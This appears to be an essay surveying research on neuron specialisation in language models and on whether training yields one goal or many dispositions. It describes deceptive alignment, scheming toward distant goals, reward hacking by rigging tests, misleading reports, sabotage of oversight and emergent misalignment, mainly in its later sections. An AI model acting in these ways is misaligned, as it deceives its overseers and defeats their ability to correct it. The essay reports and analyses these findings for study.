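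Han and colleagues selected the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between about 1,300 and 2,500 depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The average overlap was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 2,000 neurons, that means about 460 shared neurons within a domain and 120 across domains. Two random sets of that size, from a network of 2 million neurons, would share about two. Tasks in different domains therefore share many more neurons than chance would produce, but many fewer than tasks in the same domain.

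### What happened when researchers changed the neurons

Han and colleagues tested whether these neurons affect the answers by changing the activations of one task's top neurons while the model performed another task. They gave each neuron the activation it would have had on the alternative version of the problem, which should push the model towards the wrong answer if it relies on those neurons. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

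| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Fall in accuracy within domain | Fall in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

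All six models showed the same general pattern, but the average of 25.9 points overstates its strength in most domains. Formal reasoning accounts for about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs, and many of its tasks are closely related, such as addition in digits and addition in words. If each domain counts equally, the average fall is 19 points. The difference for social reasoning could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

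The size of the effect also depends on how the neurons are altered. In one Qwen model, the usual method reduced accuracy on formal reasoning by 33 points, but setting the same neurons to their average activation reduced it by only 8. The model could therefore often solve the problems without the specific information in those neurons. Averaging still reduced accuracy more within each domain than outside it.

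Tasks in the same domain also tend to use similar words, which might explain why they share neurons. To check this, Han and colleagues had a program sort the tasks into four groups, using either neuron overlap or one of four measures of similarity in wording or meaning. Groups based on neuron overlap matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The best of the other measures scored 0.39.

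They also tested a small version of GPT-2, which did well on language but could not do most of the reasoning tasks. It used different neurons for language than for everything else, but did not use clearly different neurons for each of the three kinds of reasoning. The divisions between kinds of reasoning therefore seem to depend on a model's ability to do the reasoning, not just on the words in the problems.

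The separation is clearest among the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues selected the top 5% instead of the top 0.1%, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Some narrowing of the gap is expected with larger sets, but it also suggests that a small number of specialised neurons exist alongside many shared ones.

### Finding language units with a brain-imaging method

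Neuroscientists find the brain's language regions by comparing activity when people read sentences with activity when they read lists of meaningless words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied the same test to language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They used 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the 1% of units whose activations differed most between the two. Setting these units to zero in ten models severely damaged the models' language, while doing the same to random units had little effect. One Mistral model normally continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but without its language units it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

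The selected units also behaved somewhat like the brain's language regions. They responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words or sentences with invented nouns and verbs, and least to scrambled non-words. In similar tests, removing units selected for social reasoning had the expected effect in only four of ten models, and removing units selected for demanding mental work had it in only three of ten.

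The damage to language may occur because the selected units have unusually large activations, not because they are specialised for language. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. A method that looks for large differences is likely to select these units, and setting them to zero can disrupt almost anything a model does. A random sample would usually contain fewer of them, so the comparison with random units does not rule out this explanation.

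Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues later tested the method on 16 models in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). Removing the units that seemed most relevant to social reasoning or mathematics did no more harm than removing random units. Removing units selected with arithmetic problems even affected social reasoning more than removing units selected with stories about false beliefs. The method failed, but this does not show that the models lack specialised units for these tasks.

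AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledged that a model without its language units cannot understand a problem posed in words, and so cannot solve it. Han and colleagues found that interfering with language neurons hardly affected reasoning. The two results are compatible because Han and colleagues' method selects neurons that affect narrow choices, such as between "is" and "are", and a model that makes grammatical mistakes can still understand a question.

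### Shared circuits

Hanna and colleagues used a stricter method on five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. For each task, they looked for a *circuit*, a small set of connected components that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when the rest of the network receives misleading input. Five tasks tested grammar and word meaning, and the others tested reasoning, factual knowledge or the ability to keep track of a situation.

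The median overlap between the circuits for two language tasks was only 15%, compared with 11% between the circuits for a language task and one of the other tasks. If models had one unified language system, the circuits for the language tasks should overlap heavily. Every circuit also included all of the model's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and contain the neurons that Han and colleagues studied.

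The division was clearer when Hanna and colleagues ran one task's circuit on a different task. Language circuits recovered a median of 11% of performance on other language tasks, and circuits for the remaining tasks recovered 14% on one another's tasks. Between the two groups, the medians were 1% and 5%. All of these percentages are small, so each circuit was mostly specific to its own task, but the results suggest that tasks of the same broad kind share something even when their circuits contain mostly different components.

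Other results also depend on what researchers compare:

- *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found shared units for several kinds of grammatical agreement, such as that between subject and verb.
- *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that models integrate reasoning about other minds with working out what speakers mean.
- *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that disabling neurons selective for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models it tested. Disabling neurons selective for English clearly had the opposite effect in only five, and the results changed with the method of choosing the neurons.

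### Mixture-of-experts models

In *mixture-of-experts* models, engineers divide some layers into many small networks, called *experts*, before training. A component called a *router* sends each token to a few of them. The engineers do not assign subjects to the experts, so any specialisation by topic has to come from training.

Despite the name, researchers do not usually find one expert for medicine and another for law. *Mixtral of Experts* (2024) reported that the model's router used the experts in very similar proportions for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy, though it sent the indentation in computer code to the same experts each time. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) describes a "standing committee" of experts that are active across nearly all subjects.

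Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, propose that each expert specialises in many small, unrelated topics. They found the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would use each expert, then sorted the features by meaning into about 50 groups. If an expert had a single subject, its 20 features would all fall into one group, while 20 random features would fall into about 17. In both models they tested, each expert's features fell into about 11 groups on average, so the experts were more coherent than chance but far from having one subject each.

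Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found clearer specialisation by looking at neurons inside the experts. In six models, they selected the most important 6.25% of neurons for subjects such as mathematics, medicine and code. Two samples of text on the same subject shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples on different subjects shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%. Neurons that mattered for only one subject tended to be concentrated in certain experts, but those experts also contained neurons for other subjects. This explains why a router can send text on a given topic to some experts more than others, although few experts specialise in a single topic.

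Zhou and colleagues also found that neurons specialise by format. Multiple-choice questions and writing tasks on the same subject shared about 35% of their top neurons, well below the overlap between two samples in the same format. Format may explain part of Han and colleagues' result, since seven of their nine physical tasks used the same template.

Whether an expert looks specialised also depends on how a domain is defined. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) distinguishes the kind of text an expert receives from the kind of words it makes more likely, and calls the definition of a domain an open question. Wheeler and Atkinson found the same difficulty in defining adaptive problems.

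### Why training might divide the work

Han and colleagues suggest that interference between abilities causes specialisation in language models. A reader of a detective story has to follow the grammar, work out the suspects' motives and judge whether a bullet could have come through the window. If the same neurons handled all three, their signals could become confused. During training, an adjustment that improved one ability could also damage another. Brains might specialise because using fewer neurons for each task saves energy, but that cannot explain specialisation in language models, since nothing in their prediction loss penalises active neurons.

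Lasy and colleagues use interference to explain why unrelated topics *share* an expert. Topics that rarely come up together can use the same neurons with little risk of interfering with each other. The two explanations are compatible if training separates abilities that a model needs at the same time and lets other abilities share neurons. The divisions in a trained network would then depend on which problems occur together in its data, and need not match a list of adaptive problems.

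### What learned specialisation supports

These findings support Tooby and Cosmides's claim that different problems need different machinery, at least as a claim about what efficient systems tend to develop. Training rewarded only better predictions and answers, yet it produced partly separate sets of neurons for grammar, arithmetic and physical reasoning. The findings also fit the later version of massive modularity, which requires only functional specialisation. They do not prove that separate machinery is necessary, because a network that shared more neurons across tasks might have worked just as well.

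The same findings make specialised machinery weaker evidence of innateness, because the models learned their specialised parts, even if some of the structure reflects how the people who wrote the training text think. Interfering with certain neurons in a model can also impair one learned ability and largely spare another, much as R.M.'s brain injury did. Evolutionary psychologists therefore need other evidence that a specialised part of the brain is innate, such as its presence before a child has had time to learn.

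A model can also have separate neurons for different domains without having separate procedures. Han and colleagues examined only feed-forward neurons, and some researchers think that feed-forward layers mainly store facts. If so, the specialised neurons could be like the books in Samuels's Library Model, and the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, could be part of a shared reader. Han and colleagues' results fit both this arrangement and one with a different procedure for each domain.

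These experiments all measure competence. In one of Han and colleagues' social tasks, the model is told that Ali let a colleague take the blame for a shared mistake, and has to choose between "moral" and "immoral". Neurons that help it choose "immoral" might help it recognise bad behaviour without making it less likely to behave badly itself. A model could use separate machinery for grammar, physics and moral judgement to pursue a single goal, or use the same machinery to act on many unrelated dispositions. To learn how training shapes motives, researchers have to study what models do when they can choose how to act, including whether several traits shift together after training.

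## What the debate implies for the goals that training produces

Natural selection is the best-known example of a process that used a single standard of success and shaped what creatures want. It favoured whatever promoted fitness, yet people generally want food, sex, friends, status and the welfare of their children rather than fitness itself. Some AI researchers expect training to give AI systems a similar mixture of motives, while others expect a general learner trained on one objective to acquire one general goal.

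### Why people do not pursue fitness

In 1989, Tooby and Cosmides criticised biologists who described the mind as if it maximised fitness. They thought such a mind was "impossible even in principle", since nobody can observe their own fitness. In their account, selection built mechanisms that promoted fitness in the Pleistocene, the period that ended about 12,000 years ago. People still have these mechanisms, but culture has changed the world much faster than genes can change. People who start or volunteer for modern wars, for example, do not seem to gain any fitness by doing so.

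The difference between executing adaptations and maximising fitness shows only when conditions change. A taste for sugar and a desire for fitness would both have led our ancestors to ripe fruit, but in a supermarket they lead to different choices of food. A man who wanted to maximise his fitness would donate sperm as often as clinics allowed, which most men show no interest in doing.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) added that pursuing fitness directly would take too much thought. A child who wanted only fitness would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this reasoning unnecessary. Early humans also had no way to discover DNA, so evolution would have had to supply the concept of fitness as well as the desire for it.

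### Two arguments about AI

The argument from evolution expects many dispositions:

1. Selection favoured human ancestors by one standard, fitness.
2. It produced many separate motives and no general desire for fitness.
3. Training also changes a model according to one standard, its loss or reward.
4. Training resembles selection in the respects that explain why people have many motives.
5. Training will therefore probably produce many dispositions, each tied to certain circumstances.

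The argument from generality expects one goal:

1. One general procedure trains the whole model on one objective.
2. The most reliable way to do well on varied tasks is to have a general goal, such as getting a high reward.
3. Training tends to find the most reliable way to do well.
4. A model with enough training will therefore acquire one general goal.

The fourth premise of the argument from evolution is doubtful, and so are the second and third premises of the argument from generality. Both arguments also assume a single standard, which is a simplification because language models first learn to predict text and then receive several kinds of reward.

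### Learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues distinguished what a system is *for* from what it tries to achieve. They defined an *optimiser* as a system that searches through actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Gradient descent is an optimiser, and the network it trains may become one too. If it does, its objective can differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and finding out which would require a test that separates the two, such as a blue door.

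They argued that varied tasks make a learned optimiser more likely. In their toy model, training can supply P bits of improvement, where each bit halves the range of possible behaviours. It can spend them on tuning the network's responses to N kinds of task, or on building a general ability to search. If a search worth x bits costs f(x) bits to build, the improvement on each kind of task is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

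The tasks have to share the tuning, but each gets the full benefit of the search. For example, let P = 1,000 and f(x) = 100x. With ten kinds of task, tuning alone gives each task 100 bits and search alone gives each 10. With 1,000 kinds, tuning alone gives each task 1 bit and search alone still gives each 10.

This supports a general ability to plan, but it does not show how many goals the planning serves, since people can use the same ability to plan dinners, careers and revenge. Specialised skills do not show the number of goals either. A surgeon needs knowledge of anatomy, steady hands and tact for the single goal of curing a patient.

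Some researchers have argued on other grounds that capable AI would have a unified goal. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might pay £1 for each swap, and after three swaps it would have what it started with and £3 less. They argue that capable AI would avoid such losses and so would act as if it maximised a single measure of value, which would make it predictable. The philosopher Adam Bales rejects every step of this argument, as Riley Harris explains in a summary of the paper *Will AI avoid exploitation?* For example, an agent could remember its earlier swaps and refuse one that would return it to where it started. Even a perfectly consistent agent need not have a simple goal, since a single measure of value can include friendship, music and many other things.

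### What a model can know about its objective

A serious weakness in the argument from evolution is that two of the reasons people lack a fitness goal apply much less to AI. Ancestral humans could not observe fitness and had no concept of it, whereas a language model can read about how developers train language models.

However, a model can have accurate beliefs about the training objective without adopting it as its own, a distinction made by Hubinger and colleagues. Biologists, for example, understand fitness and still use contraception. But Hamilton published his rule in 1964, so selection has had only two or three generations to favour people who act on it. By contrast, a language model can learn about rewards during pretraining, and every post-training update can then strengthen any tendency to use that knowledge to get more of them.

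A model could also seek reward as a means to something else. In one of Hubinger and colleagues' examples, developers want a robot to go to corner A, but its goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will make five trips, and training can change its goal after each of the first two but not after that. If it goes to B on the first trip, training will replace its goal and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A on the first two trips, it can go to B on the other three. Hubinger and colleagues called this *deceptive alignment*. It requires a goal that extends beyond the current task, knowledge of what training rewards, and an expectation that training will end or lose its power to change the goal. The robot's good behaviour in training would then be poor evidence of its goal.

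### Genomes, brains and weights

In an essay in Pope, Turner and colleagues' series *Shard Theory* (2022), the AI researcher Quintin Pope calls evolution "a bad analogy" for how an advanced AI would acquire its goals. Gradient descent adjusts the weights that produce a model's behaviour, whereas selection adjusts genes, which build a brain that then does its own learning. A 25-year-old has been awake for about half a billion seconds and could have learned something in any of them, while selection has had one generation in which to act. Pope therefore thinks that learning within a lifetime is the better comparison.

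This difference weakens both arguments. The genome has no direct access to the concepts a brain learns, as Byrnes's theory holds, and this may be one reason why evolved drives depend on simple cues such as sweetness. With gradient descent, by contrast, once a network represents "the score on this task", training can connect that concept directly to the network's choices, which makes a general goal easier to produce. But training can also write many narrow rules into the weights, without having to fit them into a genome. Hubinger and colleagues noted that the genome's limited capacity pushes evolution toward compact solutions, such as a general ability to search, and that ordinary training lacks this particular pressure.

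*Shard theory*, which Pope developed with Alex Turner, starts from learning within a lifetime and still predicts many motives. According to the podcast AXRP (2023), the theory focuses on what AI training and human learning have in common. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from a research centre at Berkeley, gives the example of someone whose friend smiles. The smile triggers a reward in the person's brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. Many such rewards create a *shard*, an influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts, in this case around friends. The person comes to value friendship, without necessarily valuing the reward signal that taught them to. Turner makes the general point in another essay in the series, titled "Reward is not the optimization target".

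Shard theory therefore supports the conclusion of the argument from evolution better than that argument does. But shard theory's analogy is also imperfect, because a child's rewards come from a brain that evolution shaped, while a model's rewards may be fewer and much easier to identify.

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory comes close to a blank-slate view, since it holds that people learn most of their values with the help of a few crude innate rewards. Miller cited evidence that genes influence many complex values. Political values are about 40% heritable, which means that genetic differences account for about 40% of the variation between people in the populations studied. Miller also pointed out that some traits become more heritable with age, although one might expect learning to make genes matter less. The heritability of intelligence rises from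 about 20% in infancy to 80% in adulthood.

Pope replied that shard theory is about how genes influence values, and does not predict low heritability. People can inherit different reward systems, which shape what they learn throughout life. This reply can account for the figures Miller cited, because a small inherited difference in how rewarding someone finds novelty could eventually affect their politics. But heritability is equally compatible with Miller's view that evolution built many specialised motives, so the figures don't favour either view.

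The same disagreement lies behind part of the dialogue between Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alexander suggested that punishment might teach children a rule against stealing that outlasts the punishment, an idea that resembles shard theory. Yudkowsky replied that people are not blank slates. If children learn such rules easily because evolution prepared them to, the same training might teach a network only to avoid getting caught.

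### Selecting motives by the behaviour they cause

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, proposed a way to compare these possibilities without assuming that AI resembles either evolution or a child. Many processes inside a model influence its actions, and training strengthens those that lead to rewarded behaviour. A motive will therefore tend to survive if acting on it also helps to preserve it. In their main example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a network that judges its work. Three kinds of motive could earn the maximum:

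- *Fitness-seeking:* the agent wants reward itself, or wants whatever will give its present motives influence after training.
- *Scheming:* it has a distant goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and earns rewards in order to gain the power to pursue that goal later.
- *A kludge:* it has a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge, which together happen to produce the best score.

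All three motives could lead to the same behaviour in training. Developers intend the model to be motivated to do what they want, but a model with that motive would earn less than the maximum reward if the tests contained mistakes, because correct code would fail some of them.

Mallen and Shlegeris gave the best case for the argument from generality. Suppose training introduces an unfamiliar kind of task, and the agent has no narrow motive that suits it but knows what would score well. A general desire for reward then produces the right action immediately, so training strengthens it. The same thing happens with each new kind of task. They also identified the main weakness of this argument, which is that developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as tests and a judge, and one narrow motive for each could be enough.

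Training may also stop well short of the best possible score. If a model never tries a way of cheating, training cannot reinforce it. Developers test models before release, and might offer an agent a high reward for harmful behaviour to see whether it accepts. A pure reward-seeker would take the offer and reveal itself, while a schemer would have a reason to refuse. Testing could therefore remove one kind of general goal and leave a more dangerous kind.

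A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), compares these motives to differences between people. Curiosity, a desire for status and a willingness to take risks all helped some of our ancestors, but they lead to very different careers today. It also concedes that the model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on AI motives. An agent that noticed conflicts among its motives might try to resolve them, so a kludge could become more unified after training.

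### Characters learned from text

All these theories treat motives mainly as products of reward. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, emphasize pretraining instead. To predict stories, speeches and arguments, a network has to model the people in them, including what they want. On this view, pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, or *personas*, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Rewarding a response makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it.

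An example with invented figures shows how this could work. Suppose that a model initially gives a 90% probability to the Assistant being a careful engineer and 10% to its being a cheat. A careful engineer would rig a program to pass a test 1% of the time, and a cheat 30% of the time. If training rewards rigged programs, the probability that the Assistant is a cheat rises to

(0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 77%

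The model may then lie in other situations too, because cheats often do. But if the user had asked for a rigged program, both characters might have complied 90% of the time, and the probability would stay at 10%. Marks and colleagues draw a similar contrast between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

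A persona is a set of traits rather than a single goal, and the traits go together because they go together in people, or in the stories people write. Many human motives have evolutionary origins, so a model could acquire a human-like mixture of motives from text even if its training is nothing like natural selection.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme, the network might have alien goals of its own and only play the Assistant. At the other, it might run the character as an operating system runs a program, with no goals of its own. They think training is likely to reuse existing characters, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones for arms, wings and flippers. But programs such as AlphaZero learned to pursue a goal through reinforcement alone, without any characters, so the characters could matter less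 if post-training increases greatly. Marks and colleagues did not notice their character-based account becoming less reliable during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### A coding agent in a new setting

Suppose developers train an agent on thousands of programming tasks and reward it for each test its code passes. A few of the tests are wrong, so the agent has sometimes earned rewards by rigging its code to pass them. A company then asks it to repair a payroll program and write a memo telling the manager whether the program is ready to use. Staff are entitled to one and a half times their normal pay for overtime, so someone who normally earns £20 an hour should get £300 for ten hours of overtime. One test wrongly expects £250, and no test checks the memo.

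| What drives the agent | What it does about the wrong test | What it writes in the memo |
|---|---|---|
| One goal, to get reward | Rigs the code to pass | Whatever it expects to score best |
| Several dispositions, including a habit of passing tests | Rigs the code to pass | Possibly an honest account, since no test prompts the habit |
| The persona of a careful engineer | Reports that the test is wrong | An honest account |
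| The persona of a cheat | Rigs the code to pass | That everything works |

A rigged program therefore fits three of the four descriptions. The memo may not distinguish them either, because a reward-seeker might expect a confident report to score best. Changing the reward would be more informative. If the company convinced the agent that admitting every fault would score highest, a reward-seeker should immediately become honest, while a cheat would have less reason to change. Disguising the test as an ordinary request from a colleague should weaken a habit tied to tests, but not a desire for reward. An agent with a distant goal would be the hardest to identify, since it would choose whichever answer seemed most likely to keep it in use.

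The descriptions can also overlap. The persona of an ambitious employee might want high scores above all, and a model with an otherwise careful persona could develop a habit of passing tests. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* argues that most methods of studying personas describe behaviour in familiar conditions without testing between competing explanations of a model's motives.

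## Evidence on unified and fragmented dispositions in trained models

Researchers can test whether a model's dispositions are connected by changing one and checking whether the others change too. They give a trained model a little extra training on a narrow task, called *fine-tuning*, and then test it on something unrelated. The change should spread if the dispositions all depend on one character or goal, whereas most of the model's behaviour should stay the same if they are separate.

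### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code presented as educational. Learning to write flawed code was therefore not enough to change the model's character, and what the flaws implied about whoever was writing them seems to have mattered.

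Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers, then gave it 44 prompts and counted responses as misaligned only if they were malicious or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Every set of wrong answers made the model misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. Asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

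Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training strengthened something the model had already learned.

Erosion of safety training, the explanation given in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, cannot fully account for the effect, because a version of GPT-4o never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. In the reinforcement learning experiments, however, the model without safety training changed more, so safety training may offer some protection.

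The change is also uneven. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, so most answers were not misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict which questions would produce worse answers afterwards. The type of misconduct also depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. If training had installed a single malicious goal, we would expect fewer of these differences.

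### Personas inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that most influenced misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. However, adding it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, which increased with a sarcasm feature instead.

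*Persona vectors* are a related method that starts from a description of a trait, such as a tendency to flatter. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers record the model's activity in two contrasting sets of responses and subtract one average from the other:

v = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

If a unit's activity averages 1.8 in flattering answers and 0.6 in other answers, its entry in the vector is the difference, 1.2. Adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Other researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of the five main dimensions of human personality, and found that the vectors could be combined. A model's persona therefore seems to have parts that researchers can adjust separately.

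The misalignment was easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated it from a model that had learned to write insecure code. Training on a similar amount of good health advice, which had nothing to do with programming, left only 0.5% of answers misaligned. But the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. One model can therefore have both a disposition that affects many subjects and a habit tied to one of them.

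### Cheating on programming tasks

Developers sometimes reward cheating by accident. In *reward hacking*, a model earns a reward in a way its developers did not intend, for example by rigging a program to pass its tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in the company's own training environments also became misaligned in other situations.

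Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, but their evidence was more limited. They also tried *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell a model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that cheating need not imply a bad character. A discussion of their post concluded that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made it hard to learn much from this part of the work.

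Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect when they rewarded a model for cheating on real programming problems. The model gave no misaligned answers to the 44 prompts, but it deceived people and sabotaged oversight more. Cheating, deception and sabotage are closely related, so a generally malicious character isn't needed to explain this result. Reward hacking can spread to other misconduct, but how far it spreads seems to depend on the training.

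### Preferences that fit a single ranking

Other researchers have looked for unity in what models say they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and fitted these numbers to the choices with the formula

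P(x chosen over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, which could make an agent pay for a series of pointless swaps. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.

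These results are good evidence that the choices were not random, but a consistent ranking does not require an underlying goal. Most people who write about these outcomes would prefer a cure for Alzheimer's disease to a small sum of money, and a model could learn that preference from their text. More capable models also had more similar rankings, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute mainly to overlapping training data.

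### Harder tests of consistency

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether such preferences extend sensibly to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a cleaner river to a new library should also prefer a much cleaner river to the library. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote seven versions of each from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose an outcome as that outcome improved.

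| Version of GPT-5.4 | Passed without reasoning first | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model did worse than the middle one, so consistency did not simply increase with size. The test is harsh because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, but it can also be too lenient because a model that rejects all seven passes. The improvement with reasoning fits the idea that reflection could make a mixture of motives more unified, although here the models were only answering questions.

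Consistency also depends on what the model is doing when it chooses. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked some questions without context and others as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one experiment, the models compared countries on matters such as culture and democracy. Rewording the questions significantly changed one model's choices in 10% of the tests, while changing the writing task did so in 37%.

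In a second experiment, with 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*, the overall rankings were very similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was about 2.5 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death in a given region for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

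These shifts may be changes in the model's own preferences, or the model may be portraying someone else's. A model drafting a Reddit post might choose what it expects a Reddit user to choose, much as a novelist writes opinions for a character. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations. Either way, a ranking from one context is a poor guide to a model's detailed choices in another. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites similar findings, including large differences between the values models state and the choices they make.

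### Preferences that do not motivate

A goal should affect how hard a system works as well as which option it picks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first worked out each model's ranking of outcomes, which predicted 94% of its choices on new pairs. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. A panel of language models compared pairs of finished pieces without knowing what had been promised.

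| First version compared with second | How often the panel preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Added appeal for effort, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause, or no cause | 40.5% |

An appeal for effort improved the models' work, so they could do better, but they did not do so for the outcomes they ranked highest. They might not have believed in the sponsor or might have thought extra effort would make no difference. Yet they did worse work for harmful causes, so they took some account of the consequences. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The pattern looks more like a specific learned aversion than a general ranking that drives all the models' behavior.

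### Systematic and random errors

A system with the wrong goal should make mistakes in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to divide models' errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance* is how much the answers differ from one attempt to the next. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all of it from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has an average squared error of 4, but all of it comes from variance, because the model's average answer is right. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

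Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 answers from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family to each question on science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning. Question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no better and perhaps worse on the hardest. The researchers expect advanced AI to fail more often through unpredictable accidents than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

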